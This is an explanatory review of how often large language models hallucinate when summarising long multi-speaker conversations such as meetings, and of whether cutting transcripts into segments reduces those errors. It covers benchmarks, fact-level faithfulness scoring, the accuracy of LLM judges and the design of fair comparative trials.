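# Hallucination in LLM summaries of long multi-speaker conversations, and whether segmenting the transcript reduces it

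## Summarising long conversations, and the claim that segmenting helps

Meeting summarisation means automatically writing a short account of a conversation between several people. Similar methods are used for interviews, council sessions and other long discussions. People use the summaries as minutes or task lists, or to catch up on a meeting they missed. Current systems mostly rely on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to write and rewrite prose from large amounts of text. Their summaries read fluently, but some contain statements that nothing in the conversation supports. A common proposal for reducing these errors is segmentation, which means cutting the transcript into pieces, summarising each piece separately and joining the results.

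Speech recognition software converts a recording into a transcript and labels each turn with a speaker's name or number. The transcript reads unlike an article because speakers break off mid-sentence, repeat themselves and refer to things as "it" or "that one". Transcription can also introduce errors. Asthana, Hilleli and colleagues (2023), in *Summaries, Highlights, and Action items*, a study of a prototype recap tool at Microsoft, warn that the transcript may carry one name for several people who join a call from the same conference room. A summary faithful to that transcript could still credit a decision to the wrong person.

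A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words; Asthana and colleagues count one token as 0.75 of a word. The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can process at once. If the whole transcript fits inside it, the model can summarise it in one step (single-pass summarisation). Otherwise the user has to shorten the transcript or divide it into segments, continuous stretches that the model summarises separately. Segments can end where the subject changes (topic segmentation) or after a set number of tokens, regardless of subject (fixed-length windows).

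An extractive summary copies important sentences from the transcript word for word, while an abstractive summary, the kind LLMs normally write, puts the content into new sentences. Asthana and colleagues give the example of a participant, Serena, who said "I will finish this by Friday". An extractive summary would reproduce that line, and a reader who had missed the meeting would not know what "this" was. Their abstractive model writes that Serena will finish the slides by Friday, taking the slides from an earlier remark. This substitution can introduce an error, because a model that draws on the wrong earlier remark will produce an equally fluent sentence about something else.

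### Contradictions, inventions, wrong speakers and omissions

Suppose a school holds a planning meeting. Priya reports that the roof repair will cost £4,000. Tom offers to ring the builder, but Lena replies that she has the number and will ring on Monday. Priya adds that nobody may sign a contract until the governors have met. A model produces this summary: "The roof repair will cost £6,000. Tom will ring the builder on Monday. The builder has worked for the school before."

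The transcript contradicts the summary's first sentence. The second sentence has the right task and day but the wrong speaker. The third may be true, but nobody in the meeting mentioned it. All three count as hallucinations here because the transcript either contradicts them or does not support them. The summary also leaves out the condition about the governors. That is an omission, not a hallucination, but it could do more harm than the invented detail about the builder.

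*TOFUEVAL* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of model-written dialogue summaries that professional linguists checked sentence by sentence, counts a summary sentence as supported if the dialogue states or implies it, even in different words. Its examples include errors to which conversation is especially prone. One summary presented as fact a guest's opinion that airlines had forfeited the right to regulate themselves. Another reported that a judge had allowed thousands of students to potentially graduate, when it was only possible that the ruling would allow this. Both sentences stay close to the words of the dialogue, and a hurried reader would probably miss the errors.

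### The usual test material

Most research on the subject uses a few public collections of meetings. AMI consists largely of staged meetings in which participants play a design team taking a product from kick-off to completion. ICSI contains research discussions recorded at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley. QMSum pairs 232 product, academic and committee meetings with 1,808 queries about particular points, such as one speaker's opinion. MeetingBank contains city council meetings.

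The AMI and ICSI averages below come from *Improving Abstractive Dialogue Summarization with Hierarchical Pretraining and Topic Segment* (2021), by Qi, Liu and colleagues. The QMSum averages come from *An Exploratory Study on Long Dialogue Summarization* (2021), by Zhang, Ni and colleagues. The MeetingBank row covers only the 50 MeetingBank dialogues in TofuEval.

| Collection | Average transcript | Average number of speakers |
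|---|---|---|
| AMI | 4,757 words | 4 |
| ICSI | 10,189 words | 6.2 |
| QMSum | about 9,070 tokens | 9.2 |
| MeetingBank (TofuEval sample) | 930 words | 4.9 |

Tang and colleagues chose dialogues of 800 to 1,200 words, so the last row doesn't show how long council meetings usually are. The averages also depend on which meetings are included. *Building Real-World Meeting Summarization Systems using Large Language Models* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 7,194 words for the 20 AMI meetings in its test set and 13,998 for the six ICSI meetings. It gives the usual length as 30 to 40 minutes for AMI meetings and about an hour for ICSI meetings.

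*Automatic Rephrasing of Transcripts-based Action Items* (Cohen, Kantor and colleagues, 2021), which takes examples from both AMI and ICSI, describes the transcripts as manual. A trial that uses such transcripts therefore tests the summariser without the recognition errors that an office user's transcript will contain.

### Why researchers first divided transcripts

Segmentation began as a way to get round a limit on input length. In 2021 BART, a standard summarisation model, accepted at most 1,024 tokens. An average QMSum meeting is nearly nine times as long, and Zhang and colleagues note that some exceed 20,000 tokens. They gave BART only the opening of each transcript. Its scores fell sharply as the meetings grew longer, and they thought this could be because of the truncation. The decline is therefore poor evidence about how models cope with long input, since BART never received the rest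 of the conversation.

Zhang and colleagues compared three remedies: models with larger context windows, a preliminary search that passes only the most relevant utterances to the summariser, and hierarchical models, which process the words of each turn first and then combine the turns. Another remedy is to divide the transcript and summarise each piece separately, which is appealing because the model receives every part of the conversation.

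The same constraint still applied when LLMs arrived. The version of GPT-3.5 that Laskar and colleagues tested in 2023 had a window of about 4,000 tokens, and their version of GPT-4 had about 8,000. By the 0.75 rule, an average ICSI transcript is about 13,600 tokens, too long for either. Laskar and colleagues therefore summarised every 2,500 words separately, then joined or rewrote the summaries. They called the pieces "chapters", but divided them by length, regardless of topic. They chose 2,500 words partly because longer inputs slowed the models down and, for the open models, required more expensive processors. *Action-Item-Driven Summarization of Long Meeting Transcripts* (2023) divides meetings by topic, also partly to save time, and partly to counter what its abstract describes as forgetting in LLMs.

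Segmenting a transcript is justified when it exceeds the model's input limit, regardless of how segmenting affects accuracy. Once the context window is large enough for the whole meeting, there has to be another reason to segment, and an obvious candidate is that it reduces hallucinations.

### The accuracy claim and its citations

Asthana and colleagues, from Microsoft and the University of Michigan, give that reason in the April 2025 revision of a paper they first posted in 2023. They write that processing large stretches of dialogue can cause a model to hallucinate, and that chunking, their word for dividing the dialogue, can reduce this. They cite TofuEval for the first claim and the 2021 papers by Cohen and by Qi for segmentation, but they cite nothing for the claim that chunking can reduce hallucination.

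TofuEval appeared in 2024, so the argument in this form first appeared in the revision. In the 2023 version, the reasons given for needing to work in stages were models' limited input length and their weakness at connecting distant parts of a conversation.

TofuEval shows that LLMs hallucinate when they summarise dialogue, but not that they do so more when the dialogue is longer. Tang and colleagues used 100 dialogues, half from MeetingBank and half from a collection of broadcast interviews, all within a narrow range of 800 to 1,200 words. They chose this range to fit the input limits of all their models and to be long enough to provoke errors, and they avoided longer texts because those would have been harder for people to check. They compared models, topics and collections, but the only length they related to the error rate was the summary's. That correlation was weak, at 0.18, and could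 easily be due to chance.

If anything, TofuEval gives some reason to doubt the claim. Its dialogues are about a thousand words long, less than half the size of the segments that Laskar and colleagues used, yet the five models tested, all from 2023 or earlier, still made at least one error in between 15% and 51% of their summaries. Cutting a meeting into pieces of this length would not have brought those models' error rates close to zero. It might still have brought them below the rates for a whole meeting, but TofuEval has no whole-meeting rate for comparison. The closest it comes to supporting the claim is a hypothesis from Tang and colleagues about why the error rate is higher on interviews: information on a topic tends to be spread over more turns there, and the model has to combine it. That hypothesis is about how scattered the information is, which often increases with length but is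 a different property.

Neither of the 2021 papers fills the gap. Cohen and colleagues trained models to rewrite a single action item, such as "I will do it", as a sentence that makes sense alone. They did not divide meetings by topic or summarise them. The model received ten utterances: the item, the seven before it and the two after. They scored the output by its word overlap with human versions (the ROUGE and BLEU measures) and by human ratings. Raters considered accuracy first, but the same rating also covered completeness, grammar and clarity, so there is no separate figure for unsupported content. The study also did not compare the ten utterances with a longer extract.

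Two of their observations do bear on the reasoning behind the claim. First, most of the context that an action item needs is close by. In a preliminary analysis, the seventh sentence back contributed less than 1% of it. Second, their basic model was often inaccurate even within ten utterances, because it mixed in material from unrelated parts of the input. When the researchers marked the relevant passages, judges preferred the model's sentence to a human's in 49.1% of comparisons, up from 31.8%. This fits the idea that irrelevant text misleads a model, but it also suggests that even a short input can contain such text. The test set favoured items that people had rewritten in similar ways, so harder cases may behave differently. The researchers also found that some items depended on context outside the ten utterances, and segmenting a transcript risks cutting off such context.

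Qi and colleagues used topic boundaries inside a single model that processes the whole meeting and writes one summary. The boundaries restrict attention, the mechanism by which a model relates one part of its input to another, so that each utterance connects only with others on the same topic. The aim was to reduce noise from distant parts of the meeting, which is similar to the later claim that segmenting helps. Adding the boundaries raised ROUGE-1, the measure of single-word overlap with a human summary, from 51.59 to 51.90 on AMI and from 44.03 to 44.41 on ICSI. These gains are small, and ROUGE-1 barely detects hallucination. In the school example, writing £6,000 for £4,000 would change only one word of the overlap. Tang and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that ROUGE correlates poorly with human judgements of factual consistency.

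Asthana and colleagues' own study was about whether people found two designs of meeting recap useful. They interviewed seven employees of a large software company about recaps of their own recent meetings. The system used small specialised models rather than state-of-the-art LLMs, partly because the meetings were confidential. Both designs worked on pieces of the transcript. One rewrote individual key points and tasks using up to 500 tokens of surrounding text, and the other divided the meeting into topical chapters and wrote a note on every eight utterances. No participant saw a single-pass summary of the same meeting, and the researchers did not count unsupported statements.

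The interviews show that the summaries still contained errors after the transcript was segmented. Four participants found their names paired with the wrong pronouns. One participant checked the source of a suggested task and found no mention of sending out spreadsheets, but the display showed only three utterances on either side, so the source may have been further away. The interviews don't show whether a single-pass summary would have been better or worse.

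The citations establish that models hallucinate on dialogue, and they give some reason to think that irrelevant context contributes. They do not compare hallucination rates for segmented and unsegmented transcripts. Segmenting may well reduce hallucination, but it could also increase it by separating statements that depend on each other. If Priya asks for a presentation by Thursday and Tom answers "I will do it" just after a cut, the model that summarises the second segment has to leave the task vague or guess what it is. An experiment could test which effect is larger by having the same model summarise the same transcript whole and in segments, then counting the unsupported statements in each summary.

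## Counting unsupported statements and comparing two procedures fairly

Researchers have to choose a unit before counting unsupported statements. TofuEval counted sentences, but a sentence can make several claims, so putting the same claims into fewer sentences changes the score. More recent work counts atomic facts, which are short statements that make one claim each. These are usually labeled by an LLM judge, a language model that checks or scores a summary, because a large study produces too many for people to check.

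*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in detail. Its benchmark, OmniCSEval, appeared in June 2026 and covers 1,800 conversations, including 300 meetings, and 50,400 summaries of them written by 28 models.

### From a summary to a score

The procedure starts by splitting the summary into atomic facts. Zhou and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 for this step, instructing it to leave nothing out and to make each fact understandable by itself. A splitting mistake could later look like a hallucination, so three other models checked every fact against the summary it came from. The researchers discarded any fact that at least two of these models rejected, which removed 0.22% of about 1.1 million facts.

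The invented summary of the school meeting contains four facts: the roof repair will cost £6,000, Tom will ring the builder, the call will take place on Monday, and the builder has worked for the school before.

Next, the judge needs the passages that bear on each fact. Zhou and colleagues gave DeepSeek the whole conversation. Software helped the people who labelled a sample for comparison by highlighting the quarter of the sentences most similar to the fact, up to 2,048 tokens. That saves a lot of reading, but it's risky with conversation, where people correct each other. Anyone who reads Tom's offer to ring the builder but misses Lena's reply will conclude that Tom is ringing.

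The judge then labels each fact as supported or unsupported. Sood, Gardiner and Condell (2026), in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, a study of models trained to write minutes, print the rules they gave their human annotators. As in TofuEval, a fact is supported if the transcript states or implies it, but not if it is merely plausible. If the transcript has "around 25 euros", a figure of exactly 25 euros in the summary is unsupported, but the summary may give an exact figure as an approximate one. The summary must also attribute statements to the right speaker, and a proposal does not support a claim that the participants made a decision.

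Sood and colleagues shortened long transcripts for checking and told annotators to reject facts about anything after the cut. This rule would be unsuitable for a trial of segmenting because it would penalize a summary for accurately covering the end of a meeting.

The scores are then simple fractions:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{atomic facts in the summary that the transcript supports}}{\text{all atomic facts in the summary}}$$

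$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{key facts that the summary contains}}{\text{all key facts in the conversation}}$$

The hallucination rate is one minus faithfulness. Measuring completeness also requires a list of key facts, which studies get in different ways. Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro list the key facts in each conversation and review the list, and people made the final decision on the facts it rejected. Their meetings have 19.5 key facts on average. Sood and colleagues took key facts from human-written minutes instead. The human-written meeting summaries in OmniCSEval contain only 15.1% of the key facts on Zhou and colleagues' lists, so completeness scores from the two studies are not comparable.

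Suppose the school meeting has four key facts: the £4,000 cost, Lena's responsibility for the call, the day of the call and the condition about the governors. Only the day is correct in the summary, so its faithfulness and completeness are both one out of four. If the splitter had left "Tom will ring the builder on Monday" as one statement, faithfulness would have been zero out of three. Both procedures' summaries therefore have to go through the same splitter with the same instructions.

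A summary can have a lower hallucination rate than another and still contain more false statements. Suppose a single-pass summary contains 20 statements, one of them false, while a summary joined from segments contains 60, two of them false. Segmenting lowers the hallucination rate from 5% to 3.3% but doubles the number of false statements. The longer summary may still be more useful if it contains many more of the key facts. A trial should report the number of false statements alongside faithfulness and completeness, especially because joined summaries can easily run long.

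### What ROUGE and G-Eval measure

Older studies mostly report ROUGE, which measures overlap with a human-written reference summary. They often give three versions. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. None of them uses the transcript, so if the reference leaves out most of the meeting, a true statement that goes beyond it scores no better than an invented one.

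Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues (2024), in *What's under the hood*, tested how such scores relate to errors that people had found. Four graduate students annotated 175 summaries of 35 QMSum meetings, produced by five models. For one model, an older system called LED, they also rated how much damage each kind of error did. A useful score should fall as the damage from hallucination increases, but BLEU, another measure of word overlap, rose (correlation 0.35), as did QuestEval, which generates questions from one text and looks for the answers in another (0.34). The ROUGE scores correlated only weakly with that damage (0.10 to 0.13), but ROUGE-1 tended to be lower when a summary left information out (−0.40), so it is a better guide to omissions than to hallucinations.

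The evidence that BLEU and QuestEval give higher scores to summaries with more hallucination is tentative. The correlations come from 35 summaries by one superseded model, and they are among 80 that Kirstein and colleagues calculated, about four of which would look significant by chance. The researchers also put statements attributed to the wrong speaker and unsupported conclusions in separate categories, so their "hallucination" is narrower than the term as used here. Still, none of the ten scores they tested fell appreciably as hallucination got worse, which is reason enough not to use any of them to decide whether segmenting the transcript reduces hallucination.

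G-Eval, which Yang Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, prompts GPT-4 to rate a summary on a short scale against a written criterion, such as consistency with the source. Because the prompt includes the source, GPT-4 can detect an invented statement. However, a single rating doesn't show how many facts are false or which ones. A summary with one false fact and another with three could easily both get four out of five. Zhou and colleagues describe evaluators of this type as unstable and coarse.

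### How often the judges are right

Fact-level checking is only as reliable as the judge, and ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of a judge. If 3% of facts are unsupported, a judge that accepts everything is right 97% of the time but misses every unsupported fact. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging sensitivity, the share of unsupported facts that the judge flags, and specificity, the share of supported facts that it accepts. The judge that accepts everything has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

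In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend balanced accuracy for choosing judges. In one of their cases, from safety testing at Meta, a judge that catches 57% of violations scores higher on ordinary accuracy than one that catches 76%, because violations are rare and the more sensitive judge raises more false alarms.

Zhou and colleagues compared seven judges with human labels for 2,625 facts from 120 summaries. An earlier benchmark, LongFormFact, gives much lower figures. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) built it for *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* by combining eight human-labelled collections of summaries of long texts, including QMSum. They tested GPT-4o and MiniCheck, a smaller model built to check facts.

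| Judge | Test | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | OmniCSEval | 0.871 |
| GLM-4.7 | OmniCSEval | 0.853 |
| Kimi-K2 | OmniCSEval | 0.805 |
| GPT-4o | OmniCSEval | 0.774 |
| GPT-4o | LongFormFact, average | 0.641 |
| GPT-4o | LongFormFact, QMSum only | 0.643 |
| MiniCheck | LongFormFact, average | 0.633 |
| MiniCheck | LongFormFact, QMSum only | 0.557 |

The MiniCheck rows use its best setting on average, which checks each document or section separately and keeps the highest score.

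GPT-4o appears in both tests, so newer judges can't account for the whole gap. The tasks also differ, since a judge in OmniCSEval checks one short claim at a time, whereas the human labels in LongFormFact apply to sentences or whole summaries. For QMSum, people had rated whole summaries on a scale, and Wan and colleagues counted only those with the top rating as faithful. To match these labels, a judge has to distinguish flawless summaries from slightly flawed ones exactly as the human raters did. Most of the LongFormFact summaries also come from older models, which may make different kinds of mistakes.

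The human labels in OmniCSEval may also make the judges look somewhat more accurate than they are. In difficult cases, annotators could consult other language models, and if they did, they had to look at answers from at least three. This could have shifted the labels towards what language models tend to answer, though there is no way to tell by how much.

Neither test provides much evidence about long meetings. Only 20 of the 120 OmniCSEval summaries are of meetings, and the QMSum texts in LongFormFact average 1,253 words, much shorter than a full transcript. There is some reason to expect problems with longer texts. When Wan and colleagues changed the order of the source documents, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy shifted by up to 7.8 points, even though the order should have made no difference in that collection. They recommend checking a summary against each document separately and keeping the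 highest score. Applied to a conversation, this method would accept the claim that Tom will ring the builder, because the passage containing Tom's offer supports it when read alone.

When LLM judges make mistakes, they tend to be too lenient. Two people rechecked 741 decisions by Qwen2.5-72B, the judge that Sood and colleagues used. Among the faithfulness decisions where both people disagreed with the judge, it had accepted an unsupported fact 32 times and rejected a supported one only twice. DeepSeek also appears lenient in OmniCSEval. It flagged only about 5% of all the facts in the benchmark, so it can't have wrongly rejected much more than 5% of the supported ones. Given its balanced accuracy of 0.871, it therefore catches at most about 80% of unsupported facts, assuming that the 120 test summaries resemble the rest.

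Repeating the check doesn't fix this. DeepSeek's faithfulness scores were very similar across three runs, but a judge can make the same mistake every time. People are also an imperfect standard, as Sood and colleagues' two annotators disagreed on 9% of the faithfulness items. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of summaries from four general benchmarks, the best judge disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences. Disagreement this large is a serious problem when the two procedures being compared may differ by a single percentage point.

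### How a judge's errors distort a comparison

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 3% of the facts in single-pass summaries are false, against 2% in segmented ones, so segmenting cuts the share of false facts by a third. Suppose also that the judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 87%, close to DeepSeek's balanced accuracy.

| Per 1,000 facts | Single-pass | Segmented |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | 30 | 20 |
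| False facts that the judge flags | 26.1 | 17.4 |
| True facts that the judge flags | 126.1 | 127.4 |
| All flagged facts | 152.2 | 144.8 |

The judge flags 15.2% of the single-pass facts and 14.5% of the segmented ones. Because most of the flagged facts are true, an improvement of a third looks like an improvement of about 5%.

According to Collot and colleagues, if the judge is equally accurate on both sets of summaries, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). That factor is 0.74 for a balanced accuracy of 0.871, 0.55 for 0.774 and 0.28 for 0.641. A lenient judge with the same balanced accuracy distorts the comparison less. With a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 97%, it would flag 5.2% and 4.5% of the facts, so the improvement would still look like a seventh instead of a third.

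A judge's leniency can affect comparisons even when the same judge scores every system. Sood and colleagues argue that using one judge prevents this, but the measured difference shrinks even if the judge is equally accurate on every system, and its accuracy may vary between them. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) shows that a judge that is more accurate on one side of a comparison can reverse the result. In the illustration above, if specificity were 86% on the segmented summaries and 87% on the others, the judge would flag 15.5% of the segmented facts, and the better procedure would appear worse. Segmented summaries could plausibly be harder to check, for example if they contain more phrases like "the plan" whose meaning depends on another segment.

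It is possible to correct for a judge's errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from 1978 that, for false facts, becomes:

$$\text{true share of false facts} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - (1 - \text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

For the single-pass summaries this gives (15.2% − 13%) / 0.74, or about 3%, as it should. In practice, researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from facts that people have labelled, and those estimates also have errors. In one example from Lee and colleagues, getting a confidence interval less than ten percentage points wide takes about 200 labelled items, and an interval close to that width is far too wide to detect a difference of one point. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity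 and specificity with confidence intervals, and justifying any use of one set of human labels for several models. The same caution applies when comparing two procedures, so people should label some facts from each.

### How many facts a trial needs

Even a perfect judge would need a lot of facts. To illustrate, suppose that one procedure has a true hallucination rate of 4% and the other 3%. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The standard formula for the number of facts per procedure is:

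$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.04 \times 0.96 + 0.03 \times 0.97)}{(0.04 - 0.03)^2} \approx 5{,}300$$

OmniCSEval summaries average about 22 facts, so collecting 5,300 facts per procedure requires roughly 240 summaries. That is slightly more than the number of meetings in QMSum and twelve times the 20 AMI meetings in Laskar and colleagues' test set.

The formula also holds only if errors are independent, which is unlikely. A transcript with muddled speaker labels may cause several wrong attributions in the same summary. With 22 facts per summary and a modest correlation of 0.05 between errors in the same summary, the number of facts required roughly doubles, to about 10,900. Summarising the same transcripts with both procedures and comparing the results meeting by meeting can offset some of this increase, because difficult meetings then affect both procedures. An imperfect judge also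 increases the number required. With the lenient judge described above, the basic requirement rises from 5,300 facts to about 15,000, before accounting for correlation between errors.

A small trial may include too few facts to detect a difference, so a non-significant result does not show that segmenting has no effect.

### Conditions for a fair trial

Some published trials break one or more of these conditions, which limits what their results can say about segmenting.

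- The same model, in the same version and with the same settings, writes both sets of summaries. Kirstein and colleagues divided transcripts into chunks for GPT-3.5 because of its input limit, so any difference between its summaries and those of other models could come from the model or from the chunks.
- Both procedures cover the full transcript. If the single-pass model receives only the opening, the trial measures the effect of truncation. The judge should also check every fact against the full transcript, since a later segment may contain a correction.
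- The final summaries are about the same length. Otherwise a procedure can improve its faithfulness by adding safe, trivial facts, or reduce its count of false statements by saying less.
- The judge checks individual facts without knowing which procedure produced them, and people recheck a sample from each procedure.
- The judge has played no part in producing or choosing the summaries. If a procedure writes several drafts and keeps the one that a judge prefers, the same judge will overrate the result, because the selection favours drafts whose errors it misses. A judge may also favour its own model family. Sood and colleagues recount that a GPT-4 system came top in a recent minute-writing competition with a GPT-based judge, a result that the organisers put down to such favouritism.
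- Topic cuts and fixed-length cuts are separate arms of the trial, alongside single-pass summarisation, with segments of similar average length. If topic segmentation beats only the single-pass summary, the gain could come from shorter inputs alone. It has to beat fixed-length windows as well before the placement of the cuts can take the credit.

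## What goes wrong when the whole transcript is summarised at once

OmniCSEval has the broadest figures on how well single-pass summarisation works, which is the baseline for judging whether segmenting helps. Zhou and colleagues drew the benchmark's conversations from 13 existing collections, taking 300 of each of six kinds, from everyday chats to film scripts. They gave each of 28 models the whole conversation, up to about 32,000 tokens, with a one-line prompt asking for a summary. The models date from June 2024 to November 2025 and include GPT-5, other large commercial systems, and open models with eight or nine billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

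### How often single-pass summaries hallucinate

Summaries of the benchmark's meetings were more faithful than summaries of its everyday chats, even though the meetings are nearly 50 times as long. This suggests that long input is not the main cause of hallucination. The ranges below run from the lowest-scoring model to the highest.

| Kind of conversation | Average tokens | Average speakers | Faithfulness | Completeness |
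|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily life | 215 | 2.1 | 88.7–93.9% | 56.9–86.4% |
| Customer service | 266 | 2.0 | 92.6–96.3% | 64.1–91.5% |
| Healthcare | 1,074 | 2.0 | 93.1–96.5% | 50.7–91.2% |
| Media interview | 1,683 | 5.8 | 92.9–97.5% | 36.7–70.1% |
| Meeting | 10,261 | 8.1 | 92.6–98.2% | 19.2–80.7% |
| Screenplay | 12,868 | 19.2 | 85.7–97.1% | 16.8–75.1% |

All 28 models summarised meetings more faithfully than daily chats. GPT-5 had the best scores on meetings for both faithfulness and completeness. Its faithfulness was 98.2% on meetings and 93.1% on daily chats.

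Omissions were a much bigger problem. Meetings had an average of 19.5 key facts, of which GPT-5 left out about four and GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small open model from 2024, left out about 16. Yet GLM-4-9B-Chat's meeting summaries were 96.9% faithful, so a reader could check every sentence, find almost nothing wrong, and still miss most of the key facts.

Summaries in the benchmark contain 22 facts on average. Even at 97% faithfulness, about half of summaries that long would contain at least one unsupported fact if errors were independent. Errors probably cluster, so more summaries would be free of errors and a few would contain several.

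Screenplays are only somewhat longer than meetings on average but have more than twice as many speakers. GPT-5 scored well on them, at 97.1%. GLM-Z1-9B, a small reasoning model, scored 85.7%, seven points below its score on meetings. The drop may be due to the extra speakers, to the length of the film scripts (a third of the screenplays, averaging about 23,700 tokens), or to fiction being harder to summarise than meetings, and the scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

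Writing out intermediate reasoning before answering seems to help a model find the important facts, but not to make it add fewer unsupported ones. Zhou and colleagues tested GLM-4.6 and two sizes of Qwen3 with this reasoning switched on and off. On meetings, switching it on raised completeness by 8 to 13 points and lowered faithfulness by 0.5 to 1.1 points. The pattern was similar for DeepSeek's models across all six kinds of conversation. The reasoning model R1 included 71.7% of the key facts and the ordinary model V3 included 60.1%, but R1 was slightly less faithful (95.7% against 96.2%).

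These results don't show that length makes summaries more faithful, because the six kinds of conversation also differ in other ways. Friends who are chatting tend to leave more unsaid than people in formal meetings, so a model has more to guess. A quarter of the benchmark's meetings are earnings calls, in which executives discuss their results with financial analysts. Some errors may also occur about once per summary, whatever its length. If one fact in every summary is unsupported, faithfulness will be 83% for a chat summary with six facts and 97.5% for a meeting summary with 40. The judge may also have missed more errors in the meeting summaries, since models in *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark of summaries of novels, became worse at detecting hallucinations as the source grew longer.

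The newest of the 28 models, Kimi-K2-Thinking, is from November 2025. There appear to be no comparable results on conversations for models released in 2026, so this benchmark can't show current error rates. Among the models tested, newer ones improved mainly by omitting less. On meetings, GPT-5 scored 44 points higher than the older GPT-4o on completeness but only 0.6 points higher on faithfulness, where there was little room left to improve.

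### Plausible guesses

Short chats produced the least faithful summaries in OmniCSEval, and an earlier study, *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ramprasad, Ferracane and Lipton, 2024), suggests why. It used chats from SAMSum and DialogSum, which also supplied OmniCSEval's daily-life conversations. Two linguists marked every unsupported passage in summaries by GPT-4 (June 2023 version) and Alpaca-13B, a small open model. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one unsupported passage. Earlier research had found errors in fewer than 5% of GPT-3's news summaries.

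About 38% of the two LLMs' errors were what Ramprasad and colleagues call circumstantial inferences, statements that the conversation made likely but did not establish. In one chat, Greg has to work late and asks Betsy to pick up Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", which is probably right, but neither of them says so. Such inferences made up only 1% of the errors by BART, an older summarisation model. More than half of the older models' errors were failures of logic, such as a wrong negation, which were much less common in the LLM summaries.

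In the school example, the invented claim that the builder has worked for the school before is a guess of this kind. It seems reasonable because Lena has the builder's number. Guesses like this are hard to catch because they fit everything else in the summary. How much harm they do depends on the setting. Ramprasad and colleagues point out that guessing at a family relationship in a casual chat matters less than inferring that a patient has diabetes because a doctor discussed blood sugar.

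The models made these guesses about conversations that fill less than a page, so a long transcript can't be the cause. Splitting a meeting into chat-length pieces wouldn't stop the guessing, and it could lead to more guesses by removing a sentence that contained the missing information.

### Wrong speakers and turns in the wrong order

Mistakes about who or what a statement refers to were about as common in the LLM summaries as in those of the older models, but the types differed. In BART's summaries, 95% of these mistakes were misread pronouns or nouns, while 58% of those in the LLM summaries were misattributions, which credit a statement or information to the wrong source. A misattribution usually reads naturally, so readers will notice it only if they check the transcript.

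*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) examined errors specific to summarising conversations. Llama-3.3-70B summarised 192 written chats between a person and an AI assistant, each with 4 to 20 turns, in two to nine sentences. Annotators found at least one hallucination in 70.3% of the summaries. Hallucinations about the content of a turn, such as a changed meaning or an invented remark, appeared in 62% of the summaries, and hallucinations about the speakers or the order of turns appeared in 24%.

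Errors in the order of turns often followed the same pattern. A person asks for something, the assistant asks what exactly they want, and the person explains. The summary then moves the explanation into the original request and puts the assistant's question after it, so the assistant appears to have ignored what it had just read. In a meeting, the order of turns can determine the outcome. If a summary of the school meeting puts Lena's statement that she will ring the builder before Tom's offer, Tom seems to have taken over the job.

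Ramnath and colleagues also found that 20.8% of the summaries presented a speaker's claim as fact. They call this viewpoint distortion and count it separately from hallucination because it is often harmless. But it matters in meeting minutes, where "the supplier has missed two deadlines" and "Priya said that the supplier has missed two deadlines" can have very different consequences.

The 70.3% is the share of summaries with any error at all, under strict annotation rules that could count one changed word, so it is not comparable with OmniCSEval's rates of a few percent. Most kinds of error, when they occurred, affected a single sentence. Still, the summaries contained speaker errors even though each chat had only two participants, labelled Human and Assistant. A meeting of eight people gives a model many more chances to confuse speakers.

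### What TofuEval adds

One comparison in TofuEval is still useful, although the paper is now mainly of historical interest because its models date from 2023 or earlier. Tang and colleagues asked for summaries of main topics, which are central to the conversation, and marginal topics, which the speakers barely explore. The share of sentences containing an error was much higher for the marginal topics.

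| Model and material | Main topics | Marginal topics |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five models, interviews | 17.5% | 27.8% |
| Average of five models, council meetings | 14.4% | 27.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, interviews | 8.8% | 13.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, council meetings | 4.4% | 9.4% |

When a conversation contained little about the requested topic, the four open models tended to add outside information. GPT-3.5-Turbo did this far less. It more often included off-topic material, and occasionally stated that nobody had discussed the topic. The conversations were the same length in both columns, so the increase came from what the prompt asked for.

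Some summaries combined correct details incorrectly. In one interview, three carmakers planned to cut 30,000, 30,000 and 40,000 jobs, and the summary gave the total as 300,000. Another summary described a fleet as over budget and overdue when the speaker meant its planned replacement. Larger models did not reliably avoid such mistakes. The 13-billion-parameter version of WizardLM made an error in 41.3% of its summaries of the main topics of council meetings, compared with 35.6% for the 7-billion version.

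### Why one study found rates above 50%

*From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) reports that on average between 52% and 75% of the content in LLM summaries of conversations was hallucinated. OmniCSEval reports only 2% to 7% for meetings, but the two studies measured different things, so both figures could be right.

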